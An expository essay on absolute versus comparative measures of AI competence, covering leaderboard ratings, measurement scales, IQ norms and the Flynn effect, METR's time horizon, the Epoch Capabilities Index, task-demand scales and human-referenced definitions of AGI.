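Public leaderboards of language models raise the same problems. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) explains that on Arena, a user enters a prompt, sees responses from two models and votes for one, for a tie or for "both bad". According to *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026), modern leaderboards generally rank models from such comparisons rather than absolute scores.

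Arena's scores look like Elo ratings but come from the closely related Bradley-Terry model. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) explains that Elo ratings give more weight to recent games because a chess player can improve, while Bradley-Terry weights all votes equally because it assumes a language model stays the same. Bradley-Terry still gives each language model a single number, so it can't represent cycles either.

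The votes record people's preferred response, which is not always the one that would help them achieve their goal. Users also choose the prompts, so they determine how much each kind of task counts. *Leaderboard Hacking* cites the concern that developers could train a model to specialise in the skills the prompts test most often. Such a model could rise in the ranking without improving at tasks that users rarely submit.

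## Choosing between an absolute and a comparative measure

An agent can lead a ranking and still be too unreliable to use. Suppose an engineering firm needs a bridge inspector who finds at least 95% of dangerous cracks. Three candidates examine the same test bridges and find 60%, 70% and 80%. The third is the best, but the firm shouldn't hire any of them. If they had found 96%, 97% and 98%, all three would qualify, and the firm would need the ranking to choose one.

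*Disentangling Competence and Intelligence* allows for both absolute and comparative notions of general competence but doesn't discuss when to use which. The difference between them is clearest when everyone improves equally. If a course raises each of the first three results by 15 points, the candidates will find 75%, 85% and 95%. Their order and the gaps between them stay the same, but the third candidate is now good enough. An agent's rank can also change when its competence doesn't. If a fourth candidate arrives who finds 99%, the third drops from first place to second.

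We can sort absolute scores into a ranking, but we can't recover the scores from the ranking. Absolute scores would therefore always be preferable if they were as easy to get and as reliable, but often they aren't. If the cracks in the test bridges happen to be unusually faint, all the candidates will score too low, but their order will probably still be right. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, similarly reports that AI models' results are correlated, so the error bars for comparisons between models are somewhat smaller than those for each model's own score.

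### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

In 1946, the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens classified scales by how much we can change the numbers without losing information.

| Scale | Harmless changes | Strongest kind of claim | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any change that preserves the order | A is ahead of B | Finishing places in a race |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive number and adding any number | A's lead over B is twice B's lead over C | Temperature in Celsius |
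| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive number | A has twice as much as B | Length in metres |

A claim about agents' scores is meaningful only if it stays true under every change to the scores that preserves what they measure. Suppose three agents score 1, 2 and 4. The third has twice the second's score, and the gap between them is twice the gap between the first and the second. If we multiply the scores by 10, both claims remain true. If we then add 100, the scores become 110, 120 and 140, and only the claim about gaps is still true. If we instead square the original scores, we get 1, 4 and 16. Both ratios are now four rather than two, so both claims are false, and only the order is unchanged.

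Calling one agent "twice as competent" as another requires a ratio scale of competence itself, not just of something related to it. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes two steps: from the score to what the test measures, and from that to what we care about. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test has 50% more marks than someone who gets 4, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better at maths.

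The problem is worse near the top of a scale. If one agent succeeds 99% of the time and another 90%, the first succeeds 1.1 times as often and fails a tenth as often. Its odds of success are 99 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, which is 11 times as high. All three ratios are correct, and the results give no reason to treat any one of them as the ratio of the agents' competence.

Changing the difficulty scale can even reverse the ranking of two agents. Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *I.G*, notes that capability, the area under the curve of success rate against difficulty, changes if we put difficulty on a logarithmic scale. The table compares two agents on tasks with difficulties from 0 to 7. The second scale replaces each difficulty d with log₂(d + 1), so it runs from 0 to 3.

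| Agent | Capability on the original scale | Capability on the logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to difficulty 3 and nothing harder | 3 | 2 |
| Solves half the tasks at every difficulty | 3.5 | 1.5 |

The tasks are in the same order on both scales, but the agents' capability ranking is reversed. To rank the agents this way, we need to know how far apart the difficulties are, which requires at least an interval scale.

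### Five reference points

Every score refers to something outside the agent, and how comparative a measure is depends on what that thing is. The table relates an example result, a courier delivering 60 parcels a day, to five reference points.

| Reference point | Facts about the town | Result | What could change it while the courier still delivers 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival agents | Two other couriers deliver 50 and 70 | Second of three | A rival improves or leaves |
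| A fixed human population | Couriers tested in 2000 averaged 40, with a standard deviation of 10 | Two standard deviations above average | The tester uses a newer group |
| The default | Customers would otherwise collect 20 of the parcels themselves | 40 more parcels | A collection point opens nearby |
| The best achievable result | A perfect route would allow 80 | 75% of the maximum | A new bridge shortens the perfect route |
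| The demands of the task | The round has 60 addresses spread over 12 km | Can handle a round of that size | Someone revises how to measure a round |

Only the first result depends on what other agents are doing now. The second also compares the courier with other people, but they took the test in 2000 and their scores are fixed, so the result works as an absolute measure until someone replaces the comparison group. The last row is the most absolute, provided that people can measure the demands without looking at who meets them.

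### Is a score with a default or a reference machine absolute?

A score measured from a default can arguably still be absolute, just as temperature in Celsius is not considered comparative even though its zero is the freezing point of water. Suppose one nurse catches 90% of the emergencies on a ward at night and another catches 60%. If an alarm alone would catch 30%, the nurses add 60 and 30 points, so the first adds twice as much. Without the alarm, they add 90 and 60 points, so the first adds only 1.5 times as much. Changing the default changes the ratio between the scores but not their order or the 30-point gap, like moving the zero of a thermometer.

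But unlike the freezing point of water, a default can change, because it can include other agents. If the hospital hires a doctor who would catch 80% of the emergencies without either nurse, the first nurse's gain falls from 60 points to 10. The doctor's arrival lowers the nurse's score, just as a new rival can lower a player's rank. The hospital can avoid this by keeping the old alarm as the default, which makes sense for tracking the nurse's work over the years. But to find out what it would lose if the nurse left, the hospital needs the current default, which includes the doctor.

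The reference machine in the Legg–Hutter score has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Other agents can't affect it, but changing the machine can reverse the order of two agents, as in the earlier three-agent example. If A scores higher under one reasonable machine and B scores higher under another, then which agent is more competent depends on the choice of machine as well as on the agents.

The disagreement is partly about the word "absolute", which can mean independent of other agents or independent of our choices. A Legg–Hutter score is absolute only in the first sense. An agent's gain over a fixed default is also independent of other agents, and in a single environment, changing the default doesn't change the order of the agents or the gaps between their scores. For general competence, we still have to choose how to weight the environments, so reporting which rankings hold under a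 range of weights is more informative than defending one set.

### IQ norms and the Flynn effect

Educational testing has long made a version of this distinction. A person's result depends on how a group of other people did in a norm-referenced test, and on whether the person meets a fixed standard in a criterion-referenced test. A driving test is criterion-referenced because everyone who drives well enough passes, even if nobody fails that day.

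IQ is norm-referenced. The test's publisher gives it to a representative sample, ranks the results, and fits them to a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Someone who does better than 84% of the sample gets 115, and someone who does better than about 98% gets 130. Going from 100 to 115 moves a person past 34% of people, while going from 130 to 145 moves them past only about 2%. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that the two steps are equal by definition, not because anyone has found that they are equal amounts of intelligence.

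The average IQ score stays at 100 however well people do, because publishers periodically update the norms. In 1984, the political scientist James Flynn compared people's scores on tests normed in different years and found that Americans had gained about 14 points between 1932 and 1978, or 3 points a decade, a rise now called the Flynn effect.

| | Score on the 1932 norms | Score on the 1978 norms |
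|---|---|---|
| Average American in 1932 | 100 | 86 |
| Average American in 1978 | 114 | 100 |

The average American of 1978 would have done better than about 82% of the 1932 sample, but we would see no change if we looked only at scores on up-to-date norms.

Old norms can also affect individual decisions. Clinicians often use an IQ of about 70 as one criterion for diagnosing intellectual disability. If scores rise 3 points a decade, someone who scores 68 on current norms would score about 74 on norms that are 20 years old, and so might lose access to support.

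The Flynn effect also shows that a fixed standard isn't enough to determine what has changed. The gains were large on abstract puzzles and much smaller on vocabulary and arithmetic, so Flynn doubted that intelligence had risen as much as the total scores suggested.

Norm-referenced tests also fall short as measures of general competence because they leave out abilities that everyone has, such as recognising faces and walking across a crowded room. These abilities are a large part of human competence and were hard to build into machines, but testing them doesn't help rank people. Hernández-Orallo notes that Charles Spearman, who discovered the general factor in human test results, would for the same reason never have used a maths test that every student passed or every student failed.

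The general factor describes how results vary together in a population, so it could be stronger or weaker in another group. A high score on it also doesn't show how evenly a person's abilities are spread, which requires a separate measure of generality.

Criterion-referenced tests avoid these problems, but whoever chooses the standard usually bases it on what people can do. The engineering firm probably asks for 95% of the cracks because good inspectors find that many. If nobody had ever found more than 70%, the firm might have set a lower standard and inspected its bridges more often.

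### Task length in human time

METR's time horizon measures an AI system by the length of the tasks it can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. The 50% time horizon is the time people typically take to do tasks that the system completes half the time. METR calculates it as follows:

1. Pay skilled people to do each task, and average the times of those who succeed.
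2. Run the AI system on the same tasks.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve to the system's chance of success against the logarithm of the human time.
4. Find the time at which the curve crosses 50%.

As a formula, the chance of success is

σ(α(log h − log t))

where t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon, α is the steepness of the curve, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If a system has a horizon of 2 hours and succeeds at 73% of one-hour tasks, the curve predicts 88% for half-hour tasks and 27% for four-hour tasks.

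The reference point is a particular group of people, and other AI systems don't affect the score. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people have about five years of relevant experience on average but no previous knowledge of the project, like new employees. METR's own engineers were about ten times faster on tasks from METR's codebase. If every task time were ten times shorter, a horizon of 5 hours would become 30 minutes, but the order of the AI systems and the ratios between their horizons would stay the same. If the faster group's speed advantage were greater on long tasks than on short ones, the ratios would change too.

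Time is on a ratio scale, so one horizon can be twice another, but *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* shows why competence probably isn't proportional to the horizon. Two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, had horizons of 293 and 719 minutes. If the two were proportional, this one update would have added more competence than all earlier progress in AI combined. On a logarithmic scale, the update added 1.3 doublings, compared with about 8 to get from one minute to 293.

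The post suggests that the time people need grows exponentially with a task's difficulty, so steady progress in ability would multiply the horizon. But employers pay for labour by the hour, so a system that can do tasks twice as long may be roughly twice as useful. The post accepts this argument as reasonable if "capability" means economic value.

Changing the tasks can affect the horizon more than changing the people. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer visually than for software tasks, so a 5-hour horizon would shrink to between 3 and 7.5 minutes. METR gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of about 2 minutes for making coffee in the real world. In January 2026, METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated its models' horizons. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) attributes the changes in the models' scores mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between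 runs.

The measure is least reliable for the best systems. The January set had only 31 tasks of 8 hours or longer, and a system that solves nearly all of them provides few failures for estimating its 50% horizon. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Estimates of how long the tasks take humans are also uncertain. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that correcting for this might reduce the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

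In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

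But these gains are for tasks with checkable answers. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even a very long time horizon for programming tasks doesn't reveal this weakness.

The measure may also predict ordinary work poorly. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI systems completing much shorter tasks than people had predicted by extending METR's trend. *How to game the METR plot* adds that the 2025 results depended heavily on just 14 tasks that took people 1 to 4 hours. The tasks' topics were public, so a developer could raise its score by training on them, perhaps unintentionally.

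### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one number for each AI model. Its index works much like Elo ratings, with benchmarks in the place of opponents. The predicted score of model m on benchmark b is

σ(αb(Cm − Db))

where Cm is the model's capability, Db is the benchmark's difficulty, and αb describes how sharply the benchmark separates models. Epoch estimates all of these numbers together, looking for the values that best fit the known results. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* puts the data at about 200 models and 50 benchmarks, with most models tested on only a minority of the benchmarks.

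The index depends on other models and on which benchmarks people have built, so a new benchmark can change the estimate for a model released years ago. If someone adds several hard programming tests, models that are good at programming will tend to rise on the index.

The index's zero and unit are arbitrary. Epoch first gave GPT-5 a value of 2.7, and later changed the scale so that GPT-5 had 150. A 10% higher index therefore doesn't mean that a model is 10% more capable.

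Differences are more meaningful, but they depend on the shape of σ. With the usual logistic curve, going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark requires a 1-unit increase in capability (if αb is 1), and going from 50% to 88% requires a 2-unit increase. With the complementary log-log, another common S-shaped curve, the second increase is only 1.4 times as large as the first. According to the post, this is a fairly small problem for the overall trend, since the index correlates at about 0.97 with the models' simple rank order.

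The paper's greater concern is the assumption that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape, because without that assumption we can recover only the order of the models. Developers also design benchmarks to separate the models of their day. The index has risen faster since 2024, about when models that reason at length appeared. But many reasoning benchmarks appeared then too, and the newer benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones, so the apparent acceleration could come partly from the tests.

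METR's horizon accelerated at about the same time, but according to the post, METR's longer tasks may also separate models more sharply than its shorter ones. If so, the two measures share a flaw, and the acceleration in one doesn't confirm the acceleration in the other. The post calls its evidence far from conclusive. Epoch compared its index with three other measures and found the same acceleration in two of them.

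Claims about the speed of progress need an interval scale, on which a point means the same amount of progress everywhere. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR studied Anthropic's benchmark index, which is separate from Epoch's, and found that it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. If an index rises by 10 points one year and 19 the next, doubling every value or adding 100 to it leaves the ratio at 1.9. Stretching the top of the scale would change the ratio, so the claim depends on the assumption that points are equal across the index. METR warns that the index covers easily checked tasks and may overstate the real improvement.

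### Scales of task demand

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) try to measure an AI system without reference to any others. They describe each question's demands on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural sciences and understanding other minds. Each scale has written descriptions of the levels from 0 to 5 or more, with examples, and a language model (GPT-4o) uses them to rate each question. They rated 16,108 questions this way and tested 15 models.

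A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions whose demands on the other scales are no higher. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural sciences. It answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly, but Zhou and colleagues point out that if we repeated the level-5 questions 500 times, its accuracy would fall below 40%. Its ability would still be 4.3, because its success rate at each level would be unchanged. Adding a stronger model to the comparison wouldn't change its ability either.

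They therefore call the scales absolute. Yet the levels refer to a human population. As a rule of thumb, a question is at level l if about one person in 10^(l−1) can answer it. More precisely, we look for the size of group, among 1, 10, 100 and so on, that would contain at least one person with the right answer 95% of the time. If one person in 100 can answer a question, a group of 10 includes such a person about 10% of the time, a group of 100 about 63%, and a group of 1,000 almost always. Since 1,000 is 10³, the question is at level 3. (Zhou and colleagues define the level as the highest number that meets this condition, but it has to be the lowest, because every larger group meets it too.)

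If schools improved and ten times as many people could answer the question, it would drop to level 2 under this rule, but in practice its rating would change only if someone rewrote the descriptions. Similarly, the metre was originally defined as one ten-millionth of the distance from the North Pole to the equator, but its length stayed the same when surveyors measured the Earth more accurately. The scales are absolute in this sense as long as the descriptions and the rater stay fixed. A different language model might rate some questions differently, although GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with those of five human raters.

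Zhou and colleagues also want ratio scales, on which a question at level 6 demands twice as much as one at level 3, but this is harder to accept. By their rule, about one person in 100 can answer the level-3 question and one in 100,000 the level-6 question, so the harder question is 1,000 times as demanding if we count people instead of levels. They also suggest that doubling the demand halves the log odds of success. But on the logistic curves they use, equal increases in demand reduce the log odds by equal amounts. If a curve crosses 50% at level 4.3, doubling the demand from 2 to 4 reduces the log odds from 2.3 units to 0.3. The levels support comparisons of order, and perhaps of differences, better than they support ratios.

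The first version of the test covers only written questions, and its highest category is "5 or above". It can't separate models that answer nearly all of those questions until someone writes harder ones.

### Human percentiles and the well-educated adult

Some definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) use people as the standard. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) grades AI systems by comparing them with skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of these adults, an "Expert" system the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" system the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

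The result depends heavily on the comparison population. The median adult can't translate Polish into Korean at all, so a system could match that person by producing nothing. Comparing it with skilled adults avoids this, but then we have to decide who counts as skilled. A system could also fall from Expert to Competent without changing if translators improve, perhaps with the help of AI tools. Percentiles are ordinal, and two systems that both outperform everyone get the same grade even if one is far better. The levels also can't be applied until someone chooses the tasks, which Morris and colleagues leave to later work.

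*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) uses a more fixed standard, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten equally weighted abilities taken from research on human intelligence, including reasoning, vision and memory. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

These scores don't depend on other AI systems, and once the questions and pass marks are fixed, they don't depend on how people change either. But they depend on giving the ten abilities equal weight. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories. If that ability counted for half the total and the other nine shared the rest equally, its score would fall from 57% to about 32%. A score of 57% also doesn't mean that GPT-5 can do 57% of what an educated adult can do, since many ordinary jobs require remembering what happened last week.

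### Which measure suits which question

A comparative measure usually suffices for selecting an agent, provided someone has already checked that the candidates are good enough. The best comparison uses the tasks the agent will do and gives every candidate the same interface. ARC Prize's two harnesses, for example, produced very different scores for the same model. Testing the candidates on the same tasks also cancels some of the errors their scores share.

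To track change, we need a fixed reference point, because ranks and up-to-date norms can hide an improvement that everyone shares, as they did with IQ. But fixed tests become too easy. When that happens, the same agents should take both the old test and the new one, to show how much of a change in scores comes from the test. Flynn's comparison relied on people who had taken two tests, and METR re-estimated the performance of older models when it changed its tasks.

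**Setting a threshold** requires an absolute measure, and errors in that measure matter more than they would for a ranking. Suppose a company lets an AI system work unsupervised only if its time horizon is at least 8 hours, and the system's measured horizon is 10. METR's suggested 30% correction would reduce that to 7 hours, and a 60% correction would reduce it to 4. If every candidate needed the same correction but its size was unknown, the company could still tell which candidate was best, but not whether any had passed. The threshold also has to be based on relevant tasks, because a horizon measured on programming is weak evidence about work that requires judgement.

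To **predict success on a new task**, we need to know what the task demands as well as how able the agent is, so an average over other tasks isn't enough. METR reports that GPT-5, with a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes people isn't enough to tell which group it belongs to. Zhou and colleagues trained a program to predict each model's answers from the demands of the questions, and on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks it predicted better than methods based on the questions' wording.

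They illustrate the idea with a system that has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail, because the task demands 4 on the second scale, where the system's ability is only 2. Comparing the averages would instead predict success, since the system's average ability is 2.25 and the task's average demand is 1.25.
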